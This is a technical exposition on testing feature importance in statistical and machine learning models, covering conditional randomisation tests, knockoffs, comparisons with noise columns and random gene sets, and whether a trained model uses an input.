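Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.7 and we want to test the first. In a row where the second feature equals $x$, we should draw the first from a normal distribution with mean $0.7x$ and variance $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, which is its distribution given the second. If $x = 2$, the draws centre on 1.4, and only 2.5% of them are negative. Independent standard normal noise or a shuffled copy of the first feature would be negative half the time, so many rows would combine the two features in ways that rarely occur in the real data.

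We make 99 substitute columns from the right distribution, train a model with each, and compare the errors on test rows. If 3 of the 99 do at least as well as the original, $p = (1+3)/(99+1) = 4/100$. The original is then among the best four of 100 columns, which happens at most 4% of the time for a noise feature. A single substitute would show very little, because a noise feature beats one substitute about half the time. Mentch and Zhou's test uses a single set of substitutes, but it gets its p-value by swapping trees.

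The procedure takes a lot of computation because it retrains the model for every substitute. Testing 1,000 features with the 5% level divided among them requires p-values as low as 0.00005, which means at least 19,999 substitutes for each feature and about 20 million trained models in all. Tansey and colleagues' *holdout randomisation test* avoids the retraining by keeping one trained model and redrawing the feature only in rows that were not used for training. The exchangeability argument still holds for those rows, but it would fail for the training rows because the model was fitted to the real values there, including their chance patterns.

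### What goes wrong with the wrong distribution

Mentch and Zhou deliberately violated the first premise. They generated noise columns that each had a correlation of 0.7 with a real feature, and replaced these columns with independent noise. In the same set-up with different substitutes, replacement tests had rejected about 5% of the time. With independent noise, they rejected with very high probability at all but the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. This probability rose with the number of noise columns, and rose faster when the signal was stronger.

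Their earlier simulations suggest why. When the signal is strong, independent noise columns harm bagged trees more than correlated ones do. Replacing correlated noise with independent noise therefore raises the error, which makes the original columns look valuable.

As with the drop test, the rejections were correct for the hypothesis tested, because the original columns were related to other features and so were not interchangeable with independent noise. But the rejections were not evidence that the columns contained information about the outcome.

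This failure is arguably worse than that of the drop test, because shuffled substitutes mislead when the data are good, while the drop test misleads mostly when the data are very noisy. Mentch and Zhou also think it is more likely in practice, since features are usually correlated and an analyst who wants a substitute will often just shuffle the column. If a feature beats its substitute but the model predicts even better with neither column, this suggests that the substitute is harmful, though an informative feature in a badly overfitted model could produce the same pattern.

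Mentch and Zhou also found misleading rejections with the opposite mismatch, when they replaced independent noise with correlated noise. The substitute therefore has to match the feature's dependence on the other features. Making every substitute resemble the other features would not be a safe default.

### Finding the right distribution

Shuffling within groups works for the umbrella because the forecast has only two values. With twenty continuous features, every row is likely to be unique, so each group would contain only one row. We could sort the rows into bins of similar cases, but Berrett and colleagues point out that conditional independence need not hold within a bin. If the forecast gave a probability of rain and we put everything above 50% into one bin, both rain and the neighbour carrying the umbrella would still be more common at 95% than at 55%, so the two would be correlated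 within the bin.

Berrett and colleagues' own method shuffles the column but gives a higher probability to arrangements that fit the other features. If $q(x \mid z)$ is the density of the feature given the others, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of these densities over the rows. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.7, if both features are 1 in one row and 0 in another, the method swaps the first feature's two values about 20% of the time, whereas an ordinary shuffle would swap them half the time. Because the method reuses the feature's own values, it preserves any peculiarities of their distribution, but the analyst still has to know or estimate $q$.

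The conditional approach therefore requires modelling the features rather than the outcome. Candès and colleagues argue that this is often preferable. In genetics, researchers can learn how genetic variants depend on each other from the many genomes available without disease status. An experimenter who assigns a feature at random knows its distribution exactly. Modelling the outcome can fail even in a simple case. With 500 rows, 200 features and an outcome decided by coin tosses, the standard p-value from logistic regression fell below 5% in about 17% of 10,000 simulations, when it should have done so in about 5%.

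For most tables, however, the conditional distribution is an estimate. Berrett and colleagues prove that errors in this estimate can raise the false positive rate above its nominal level by at most the *total variation distance* between the estimated and true distributions of the whole column. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The guarantee is weak for long columns. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the analyst assumes 0.6, the distance is above 0.9 with 500 rows, so the bound allows almost any false positive rate.

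The limit covers every way of scoring the columns, even one designed to detect the analyst's error. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that the actual loss of control is usually much smaller and derives tighter limits for scores based on a model's loss. As the model approaches the best possible predictor, it depends less on a noise feature, so errors in the feature's substitute matter less. Bagged full-depth trees on noisy data benefit little from this.

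### Knockoffs

Knockoffs let an analyst test many features with one trained model. Candès and colleagues define them as variables made without using the outcome, such that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the original features and knockoffs unchanged.

The second property also requires the substitutes to have the right relationship with each other. Suppose we draw a substitute for each of the two features with a correlation of 0.7 from its distribution given the other feature. Each substitute is fine by itself, but the pair does not meet this requirement.

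| Correlation of a substitute with | Separate conditional draws | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| its own original | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| the other original | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the other substitute | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Swapping both originals for separate draws would change the correlation between the two columns from 0.70 to 0.34, which a learner could detect. Knockoffs keep it at 0.70. Each knockoff's correlation with its own original could be anything from 0.40 to 1 here, and lower values are better because a near-copy is hard to tell apart from its original. One general method makes the knockoffs one at a time, drawing each from its feature's distribution given all the other features and the knockoffs made so far. Candès and colleagues mostly use a simpler approximation that matches only the means and correlations.

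The test trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together and gives each feature the score

$$W_j = \text{importance of } X_j - \text{importance of its knockoff}.$$

The importance measure can be almost anything, such as the size of a lasso coefficient, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of that feature's score and leaves the other scores alone. For a noise feature, $W_j$ is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and the signs for different noise features are like independent coin tosses. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many noise features have large positive ones. The analyst selects the features that score at least $t$, with $t$ the lowest threshold at which

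$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of noise features among those selected, at or below $q$. For example, if 40 features score at least $t$ and 3 score $-t$ or less, the estimated share is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

The faster method is poorly suited to judging a single feature. A positive score is weak evidence, since half of all noise features have one too, and the guarantee covers the selected set as a whole. At $q$ = 10%, the rule selects either at least ten features or none, because the numerator is at least 1. An analyst with one new blood marker to assess needs the conditional randomisation test instead. Candès and colleagues also found that test more powerful in simulations, though it requires much more computation.

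Applying approximate knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease produced twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. This shows that the method can be sensitive on real data. It doesn't show that the additional discoveries are correct, because nobody knows which genetic variants matter.

### Semi-knockoffs

The holdout test needs rows that the model has not seen, and reserving them is a problem when there are only a few hundred rows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues designed semi-knockoffs to avoid setting rows aside. Their method works with any trained model. It compares two substitutes for the original column, only one of which uses the outcome, and never compares a substitute with the column itself.

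The method builds two substitutes for the feature. The first starts from a prediction based on the other features, and the second from a prediction that also uses the outcome. To each prediction, the method adds a randomly chosen residual from the same regression. It then runs the trained model with each substitute in turn and compares the losses row by row with a paired test. If the feature is independent of the outcome given the other features, the outcome does not improve the prediction of the feature, and the two substitutes have the same distribution. Training the model on the original values then gives neither substitute an advantage. If the feature has information about the outcome that the other features lack, the second substitute will usually be closer to the real value, and the model should predict better with it.

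In the normal example, suppose that the outcome is the first feature plus noise of variance 1, and consider a row where the second feature is 1 and the outcome is 2.7. Without the outcome, the best prediction of the first feature is 0.7. With it, the best prediction is

$$0.7 + \frac{0.51}{0.51 + 1}\,(2.7 - 0.7) \approx 1.38.$$

If the outcome did not depend on the first feature, both predictions would be 0.7.

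This use of the outcome violates the second premise of the replacement argument, but the method relies on the symmetry between the two substitutes instead. The symmetry also helps when a feature varies more in some rows than in others. Shuffled residuals then have the wrong spread, but under conditional independence both substitutes have the same wrong spread. The method can still miss a dependence that leaves the feature's average unchanged, because both regressions would then make the same predictions.

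Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid for any sample size if the two regressions are exactly right. In practice, an analyst has to estimate both regressions, and the second requires modelling the outcome's relationship with the feature, which the conditional randomisation test was meant to avoid. For estimated regressions, the researchers prove that the two sets of losses become more alike under conditional independence, and conjecture that the error control still holds.

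### Comparing features with added noise columns

It takes less computation to add a few noise columns to the table and keep only the features that are more important than the noise. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turn this into a formal test in *When Features Beat Noise*. They add columns of independent noise (one to five in their simulations), draw many new samples of rows with replacement, and train a model on each. They then test whether each feature's importance tends to exceed that of the most important noise column.

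If a feature is interchangeable with $l$ noise columns, its chance of ranking above all of them in any one sample is $1/(l+1)$, or one in six with five columns. Adding columns makes the test stricter but also makes weak real features harder to find.

Sinha and colleagues state the hypothesis that the feature and the outcome are independent, without regard to the other features. The umbrella is not independent of rain, so this method could correctly select it even though it adds nothing to the forecast. In an exclusive-or, by contrast, each input is independent of the outcome, so the stated hypothesis is true, but a model that learns the pattern will rank both inputs far above any noise column. To be interchangeable with added noise, a feature must therefore be unrelated to the other features as well as independent of the outcome, as in the first row of the table of substitutes.

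Another concern is that the repeated samples all come from the same table and contain the same noise columns. If a noise feature happens to fit the outcome better than the added columns in that table, it will tend to beat them in most of the samples. Drawing more samples makes this chance result look more certain without adding any data. With one added column and a very large number of samples, a noise feature could pass in nearly half of all datasets. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are not fully independent but treat them as approximately so, and report that false positives stayed under control in their simulations.

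The method may still be useful for choosing a short list of predictors. On a credit-card fraud dataset, it kept 24% of the features, and the resulting model detected fraud slightly better than models using 93% or more of them. On speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, it kept only two features, and the model did worse on all three reported measures. Neither result shows whether the features it kept had unique information.

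### Why no test works without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test can do without knowledge of the conditional distribution when the other features are continuous. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every dependent distribution, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds at every sample size, so more rows do not help.

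The proof encodes the feature in the digits of another. Suppose that a sensor reading has unique information about the outcome, that the only other feature is temperature, and that some test rejects conditional independence 80% of the time. In one row, the reading is 47 and the temperature is 20.3. Now suppose that the temperature in that row is instead 20.30000000047, and that the final digits of every temperature encode that row's reading. The data barely change, so the test still rejects about 80% of the time. But the full temperature value now determines the reading, so the reading adds nothing, and all these rejections are false positives. A test with few false positives in the second case must therefore also reject rarely in the first, where the reading does add information.

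A test could be designed to detect hidden digits, so Shah and Peters consider many ways of hiding them and show that the test must fail to detect at least one. They also add a little noise so that the second world has an ordinary continuous distribution.

Conditional draws are consistent with the theorem. In the second world, the temperature determines the reading, so the right substitute would be identical to the original and the test would never reject. An analyst who did not know about the digits would draw from a smooth distribution instead, which would violate the first premise. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the feature's distribution given the others is known, or when the other features take only a few values, as the forecast does.

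Their own test predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. Its validity in large samples rests on a different assumption, that the product of the two average squared prediction errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, and on some milder conditions. A good prediction of one can therefore partly make up for a poor prediction of the other. But the test cannot detect an exclusive-or, because the residuals are positively correlated when the second input is 0 and negatively correlated when it is 1, and the two correlations cancel.

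Thermometers are unlikely to encode sensor readings in their final digits, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) doubts that the theorem explains why popular tests fail on ordinary data. The paper studies a widely used family of tests that compare residuals in a more flexible way, and traces their false positives largely to errors in estimating how variables depend on the conditioning features. The settings needed to detect real dependence also tended to increase the false positives. The practical problem is therefore the same kind of estimation error that leads to bad substitutes. Checking the model of the features is probably a better use of an analyst's time than looking for a test that does not need one.

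### What a rejection or a non-rejection leaves open

Even when all the premises hold, a rejection shows only that the feature has some information about the outcome that the other features lack. That information may be too little to make the feature worth measuring.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show that the feature causes the outcome. A fever may improve the prediction of flu whatever other features are in the data, but lowering the fever does not remove the virus. Raskutti and colleagues therefore define conditional relevance and causal relevance separately.

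A rejection from a replace-and-refit test also may not apply to a particular trained model. The test trains new models, and the one that a hospital already uses may ignore the feature. The holdout test runs the trained model itself, so it is more informative about that model. If the model ignored the feature, every substitute would give exactly the same error as the original, and the p-value would be 1.

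Failure to reject is weaker evidence still, because it has many possible explanations. The exchangeability argument protects against false positives even when the learner is bad, but it does not help the learner detect a real dependence. Linear regression, for example, misses an exclusive-or, and a score based on squared error can miss a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome. For a fixed model and a conditional substitute, Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero score implies conditional dependence, however poor the model, but that a score of zero does not imply independence, even if the model is the best possible for squared error.

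Sometimes there is very little to detect. If a feature has a correlation of 0.99 with another, the two share all but 2% of their variance, and a correct substitute has a correlation of 0.98 with the original. The feature could be one of the strongest predictors in the table and still be almost impossible to distinguish from its substitute. To show that a feature has no unique information, one therefore needs to show that the same test, with the same learner and number of rows, would have detected a contribution large enough to matter.

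## Comparing selected features with randomly chosen ones

Researchers can also test whether a chosen set of features is better than an arbitrary one by comparing it with a set of the same size picked at random from the same table. The random set contains real features instead of synthetic noise, and many of them may be informative. The chosen set can therefore fail to outperform it even if each chosen feature carries information about the outcome.

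### Random gene signatures in breast cancer

A *gene signature* is a list of genes whose combined activity gives a score. Many cancer researchers derived a signature of some process, such as wound healing, from animals or cell cultures and then showed that it predicted the survival of breast cancer patients. They took this as evidence that the process matters in human breast cancer.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) applied the same argument to signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer. For each signature, they gave each of 295 Dutch patients a score and compared the survival of patients above and below the median. Survival differed significantly between the two groups for a signature of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, and also for a signature of social defeat in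 mice.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47 signatures, 42 predicted survival, but 11 predicted it less well than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors. Even among single genes, 26% were significant at the usual 5% level.

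Venet and colleagues attribute this to cell division, which is faster in more dangerous tumours. They built an index of cell division from 131 genes whose activity closely follows a known marker of dividing cells in normal tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index. When they subtracted the part of each gene's activity that the index predicts, most signatures lost most of their association with survival. Subtracting an index shuffled among patients had no such effect, so the loss wasn't just a result of altering the data.

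*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends one signature, objects that the unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects, that nobody had specified in advance whether a high score should be good or bad, and that a random signature that works in one group of patients will fail in others. The second objection is fair but makes little difference. Among random sets with the same sizes as 1,890 signatures from a general database, 77% were significant. Even if specifying the direction in advance halved that share, it would still be far higher than expected by chance.

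The third point is partly wrong. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, repeatedly split datasets in half and tested random sets of 64 genes in both halves. For bladder cancer, 28% of the sets were significant in each half and 12% in both, compared with the 8% expected if results in the two halves were independent. This is weaker evidence than a test on new patients, because halves of one dataset are more alike than patients from two hospitals.

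Shimoni also found that cell division can't be the whole explanation. Random sets predicted survival more often than expected in 17 of 34 cancer datasets and less often in seven. Adjusting for cell division removed the excess in only two of the 17. Shimoni suggests that many datasets mix subtypes of a disease. If two subtypes differ in survival and in thousands of genes, almost any set of genes will tell them apart and therefore predict survival. In a dataset that combined two kinds of brain tumour with very different prospects, 99% of random sets significantly predicted survival.

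Published signatures may still be better than random ones on average. *Re-evaluation of publicly available gene-expression databases using machine-learning* (Tschodu, Lippoldt and colleagues, 2023) found that 33 published signatures tended to predict better than random sets of 20 genes in eight breast cancer datasets. The published signatures varied in size, so the comparison did not control for the number of genes. For one signature of similar size to the random sets, with 26 genes, 44% of the random sets did better.

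### Why any ten genes can do well

Suppose that 1,000 genes all reflect one signal $S$, such as the rate of cell division, and that each adds an independent error:

$$X_j = S + E_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}(E_j) = 1.$$

The errors partly cancel in an average, so the average of any $k$ genes has a correlation with the signal of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}.$$

The correlation with $S$ is 0.71 for one gene, 0.95 for ten and 0.9995 for all 1,000. If the outcome depends on the genes only through $S$, any ten genes reach 95% of the highest possible correlation with the outcome. A selection algorithm will still return ten particular genes, mostly those whose errors happen to fit the training outcomes, and it will probably return different ones if we run it on data from new patients.

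The chosen ten genes are informative, since a model with only those ten columns predicts well and would have no predictive power if we replaced them with random numbers. But they are also replaceable, because each gene in the full table adds almost nothing that the others don't already provide. The unexplained variance of $S$ is 1/1,000 with 999 genes and 1/1,001 with all 1,000. As with exact copies, the genes are essential only as a group.

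Selection matters more when informative features are rare. If 26% of genes are informative, a random ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten genes in 10,000 are informative, the chance falls to about 1%. Selection also matters when there are several signals. With ten signals and 100 near-copies of each, a random ten will cover only six or seven signals on average, while a good algorithm could cover all ten.

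### One signature, two tests

Geneticists have names for these two hypotheses. In *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data*, the *self-contained* null hypothesis is that the genes in a set are unrelated to a trait, and the *competitive* null hypothesis is that they are no more strongly related to it than the genes outside the set.

Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, tested both kinds of claim on a gene signature for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They selected ten of 9,983 genes using data from 242 patients and 42 healthy volunteers, then tested a model using those genes on 53 other people. They measured its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. The model's AUC was 1, the maximum, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

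To test whether the procedure had learned anything, they shuffled the diagnoses in the training data and repeated the selection and training 1,000 times. None of these models matched the original (p = 0.001). To test whether the ten selected genes were better than random ones, they trained the same kind of model on 2,000 random sets of ten genes, and 12.5% of these models also scored 1. When they drew the random sets from the 300 genes that had passed the first stage of selection, 67.6% did. This is to be expected when 83% of all the genes differ between sick and healthy people. When they repeated the selection on 200 resampled versions of the data, the resulting lists contained 109 different genes in total.

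Kolev and colleagues conclude that the particular genes are "close to arbitrary". That fits the easy task, where the best random sets reached the maximum possible score. It seems too strong for the harder task of telling sepsis patients from other patients in intensive care. There the signature's AUC was 0.734, the random average was 0.659, and only 7.1% of random sets did as well as the signature. This misses the usual 5% threshold, but that doesn't show that the signature is no better than a typical random set.

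The random sets in this study had the same size, came from the same pool and went through the same training. Even so, a p-value from random sets needs care when the chosen genes belong to one biological process. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* warns that sampling genes at random assumes they are independent. If a set's score is the average of a statistic over 50 genes, and those genes have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the score is over three times what it would be for independent genes. Such a set will often look extreme, in either direction, without being special.

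### Benchmarks of feature selection

The same comparison can test a selection algorithm rather than a particular list. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, used each of eight algorithms to select 100 genes from four breast cancer datasets. With the classifier that worked best overall, random genes gave an average AUC of 0.62. Genes chosen by the algorithms gave 0.58 to 0.66, and no algorithm was significantly better than random selection.

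Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, extended the idea to 30 datasets, most of them on gene activity. They trained random forests on random subsets of 83 sizes, from one feature to 2,000, with 20 draws per size. They report that subsets with as little as 0.02% to 1% of the features matched or outperformed both the full table and published selections in 28 of the 30 datasets.

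The figure of 28 comes from comparing random subsets with the full set of features. In the paper's results table, the subsets equalled or beat the full model in 15 datasets and came within 5% of its AUC in another 13. This is good evidence that the datasets contain redundant features, but it doesn't show that selection is useless. One of the two failures was Dexter, where the task is to recognise news articles about company takeovers. The paper is inconsistent about the other, which is listed as Madelon, an artificial dataset, in the table but as Dorothea, which concerns drug activity, in the text.

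Neekhra and colleagues compare random subsets with published selections in only six cases. In five of them, they report the accuracy of a single random set of the same size:

| Data and number of genes selected | Accuracy with selected genes (%) | One random set of the same size | Ensemble of nine models on random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tumours, 50 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| Leukaemia, 35 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 90.1 |
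| Leukaemia, 51 | 98.6 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Leukaemia, 51 (another selection) | 99.4 | 86.0 | 96.0, with 200 genes per model |
| Lung lining cells, 5 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 64.7 |

Selected genes outperformed random ones in all five equal-size comparisons, by 7 to 13 percentage points. Random genes sometimes matched them, but only with larger sets or in an ensemble. An ensemble of nine models with 35 random genes each can use up to 315 genes and also benefits from averaging, so a fair comparison would be with an ensemble built on selected genes. In the sixth case, the selected set had the advantage of size, and its 500 genes reached 94.2%, against 93.5% for 100 random genes.

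The selected sets may also have had an unfair advantage. If researchers choose genes using patients who later appear in the test set, the measured accuracy will be too high. Kolev and colleagues avoided this by repeating the selection within each training portion of the data.

Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues (2026), in *Worse than Random*, always compared selected and random feature sets of the same size. They studied *unsupervised* selection, which chooses features without looking at the outcome, for instance by keeping those that vary most. They compared eight methods with the average of 100 random selections on 23 datasets, using five classifiers and one clustering algorithm. They needed the average because a single random selection can score well by luck. With few features, the best and worst random selections differed by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

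No method was significantly better than random selection overall. For classification, SCFS and MCFS, which are designed to preserve clusters in the data, ranked ahead of random selection. For clustering, LLSRFS and the Laplacian Score, which are designed to keep similar data points close together, ranked highest. SOGFS, VCSDFS and a simple correlation-based method ranked behind random selection in almost all comparisons. A method's score was more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%.

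Results differed widely between datasets, which these overall rankings don't show. On Madelon, which has a few relevant features among many irrelevant ones, two simple methods clearly beat random selection. On all seven image datasets, keeping the pixels that vary most gave worse classification than choosing pixels at random. Rajabinasab and colleagues suggest that such methods pick many neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing, while a random choice covers the whole image. This is like choosing many copies of the same few signals in the ten-signal example.

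Selected genes also do better for some biological questions. *BAGE*, a 2026 study that predicts people's age from gene activity in their blood, found that selected genes beat random sets of nearly every size from 50 to 2,000 genes.

### Which claims of importance survive

Comparison with random features most weakens arguments that infer mechanism from prediction. If most random sets of genes predict survival, a wound-healing signature that also predicts it is hardly evidence that wound healing drives the disease. Venet and colleagues compare this kind of argument to finding that people live longer in countries with more televisions per household. Televisions predict life expectancy, but so does almost anything else that comes with wealth.

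A similar problem affects claims about the structure of a model. Some neural networks have connections that follow known biological pathways, and their designers credit this knowledge for the networks' accuracy. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) replaced these connections in 15 such models with the same number of random ones. Three models improved and the other 12 did not change significantly. The benefit apparently came from having few connections, which regularises the model, much as noise columns do in bagging.

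Features that the algorithm leaves out can also be important. In the example with 1,000 near-copies, the 990 genes it did not choose are just as informative as the ten it chose.

A signature's practical value does not depend on whether other genes would work equally well. A hospital that wants a cheap test only needs ten genes that work. Venet and colleagues say explicitly that their results have no bearing on clinical usefulness.

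Some predictors are also much harder to replace than others. *Comparative analysis of molecular signatures reveals a hybrid approach in breast cancer* combined gene activity with the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a standard score based on tumour size, tumour grade and lymph nodes. The selected genes varied depending on which patients were used for training, but the index was always preferred to the gene data.

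Performing worse than random sets is also not evidence against a causal role. One of the 1,000 near-copies could cause the signal in all the others and still predict no better than they do. Researchers would have to change that gene's activity in an experiment to find out whether it does.

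## Whether a trained model uses an input

A hospital that already runs a model to predict heart attacks may want to know whether that model uses the patient's weight. It can't find this out from refitting scores. "Uses" can also mean two things here: that the model's output changes when the recorded weight changes, or that its accuracy falls when the recorded weight is wrong. A model that uses weight in the second sense must also use it in the first, but the reverse isn't true, because outputs can change without any loss of accuracy.

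### Changes in output and changes in accuracy

Raskutti and colleagues define the first meaning precisely. A feature is *functionally null* for a rule $f$ if some rule $g$ that takes only the other features gives the same output everywhere:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every possible input } x.$$

A trained model does not use a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the output. This definition doesn't depend on the outcome or on how often particular input values occur, so in principle one could check it by running the model, without any data.

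A weaker, local version requires this only for inputs close to a given case. Suppose a decision tree splits on floor area only at 80 square metres. Changing the area of a 120-square-metre flat to 119 or 121 doesn't change the prediction, so area is locally null for that flat even though the tree uses it. Methods based on derivatives can mislead for a similar reason. Raskutti and colleagues found that a classifier of handwritten digits had derivatives close to zero with respect to the pixels for the images it classified most confidently. The output was already near its maximum, so small changes in the pixels hardly affected it.

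A model can also use a feature for some cases and not for others. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that outputs $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $x_2$ otherwise. On average $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important, but each prediction uses only one of them. The paper's method replaces a feature's value in a single case with values that are plausible given the other features, and measures how much the output changes. In a model of hourly bike rentals, it showed that the hour mattered most during the morning and evening commutes on working days.

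For squared error, a short calculation connects the two meanings. Let $f$ be the model's prediction for a test row and $\tilde f$ its prediction after we shuffle one column. Then

$$\text{Shuffle}_j = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \tilde f)^2\bigr]}_{\text{output change}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f)(f - \tilde f)\bigr]}_{\text{cross term}}.$$

For a perfect predictor, $Y - f$ is always zero, so the cross term is zero and, as Borgonovo and colleagues point out, the rise in error equals the output change. For other models the two can differ widely. Wang and colleagues define permutation importance as the output change alone, while Breiman's original score is the full rise in error, so two papers can report different "permutation importances" for the same model.

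### Models that predict alike but use different inputs

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical, with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows five rules. Three are for an outcome equal to the features' shared value, and two are for an outcome that has variance 1 and is unrelated to the features.

| Outcome | Rule | Error on real data | Error after shuffling $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the features | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
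| Equal to the features | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal to the features | $x_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated to the features | always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the features | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 3 |

For each outcome, all the rules give the same predictions on every row that can occur. Raskutti and colleagues show that the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ still uses $x_1$, because its output changes from 0 at the input (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 0), where only $x_1$ is different. More real data would never distinguish this rule from $x_2$, because that requires inputs in which the copies differ. Shuffling produces such inputs.

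In all five rows, $x_1$ adds no information about the outcome beyond what $x_2$ provides. The last rule is the earlier example in which a feature unrelated to the outcome has a positive shuffling score.

Ewald and colleagues found a rule very similar to that one in a linear model they had trained on 7,000 rows. One feature was a copy of another with a tiny added error (standard deviation 0.001), and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which nearly cancel on real rows. Because the two features are so similar, the training data barely constrain either weight. Each has a standard error of about 1.2, so a value of 0.36 could easily have arisen by chance. Shuffling $x_1$ makes these terms add about 0.26 to the squared error, which is 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103.

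The difference between use and information also matters for fairness. A lender's model that doesn't take sex as an input can't use it in the functional sense, but its decisions may still differ between men and women because other inputs are correlated with sex. Raskutti and colleagues classify common fairness criteria by this difference. *Demographic parity* requires the decisions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. *Individual fairness*, on their reading, requires that the output for a given person not change with the attribute.

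### Why noise features have no accuracy score at prediction time

Noise columns can improve a model enough to pass a drop test. Shuffling the same columns gives a different result, at least if they are independent of everything else.

Let $N$ be a block of noise columns that is independent of the real features $X$ and the outcome $Y$ taken together, and let $f$ be any model trained on other rows. Shuffling $N$ among the test rows gives $\tilde N$. This block is also independent of $X$ and $Y$, and its values have the same distribution as before, so

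$$(\tilde N, X, Y) \overset{d}{=} (N, X, Y) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde N, X))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(N, X))\bigr].$$

The expected score is zero for every model and every loss, no matter how much the output depends on the noise. On any one test set, the score usually differs slightly from zero, but it is as likely to be negative as positive.

Shuffling an input can change individual predictions without changing the average error. In the invented table of flats, replacing area with a scrambled column and refitting gave the rule 2 × rooms + 0.2 × scrambled area, with a test error of 1.2. If we shuffle the scrambled column again in the test rows, the error averaged over all 24 orders is still 1.2. The average squared change in the predictions is 0.4, but the cross term is −0.4, so the two cancel.

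For squared error, the noise values actually do harm at prediction time. Let $\bar f(X)$ be the model's average prediction over all values of the noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(N,X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \bar f(X))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(N,X) \mid X)\bigr].$$

The last term can't be negative. In the table of flats it is 0.2, so the error falls from 1.2 to 1.0 if we always enter the scrambled column's average, which is 0. Someone using augmented bagging could likewise reduce its error by averaging each prediction over many fresh draws of the noise.

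Drop-and-refit can still show a gain from columns that help only during training. In the earlier one-feature regression, dropping the noise columns and refitting raises the expected error from 4.20 to 5.00, because the fitted weight is no longer shrunk. If we instead shuffle the noise columns at prediction time, the weight stays small and the error stays at 4.20, so the columns' values contribute nothing to the finished model's accuracy.

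This result requires test rows that were not used in training. On the training rows, Hooker and Mentch's formula for a least-squares rule gives a positive score to any noise feature whose fitted weight isn't exactly zero.

The noise must also be independent of the other features. If a noise feature is correlated with them, as the neighbour's umbrella is, shuffling it can raise the error. Only drawing its values conditional on the other features is sure to leave the expected error unchanged.

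### Combinations absent from the training data

Shuffling creates unrealistic rows, which can distort the scores of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. If we shuffle the pregnancy column, we evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the effect in a simulation with ten features, each between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum with very little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still ranked the features correctly for the linear models. For the forests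 and networks, it ranked those two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2.

More training data only partly solved the problem. In a variant where the two correlated features had weights of 0.8, they still tended to rank above features with a weight of 1 in small samples. In larger samples, this error disappeared if the correlation was weak, but a strong correlation still produced a smaller error at 5,000 rows.

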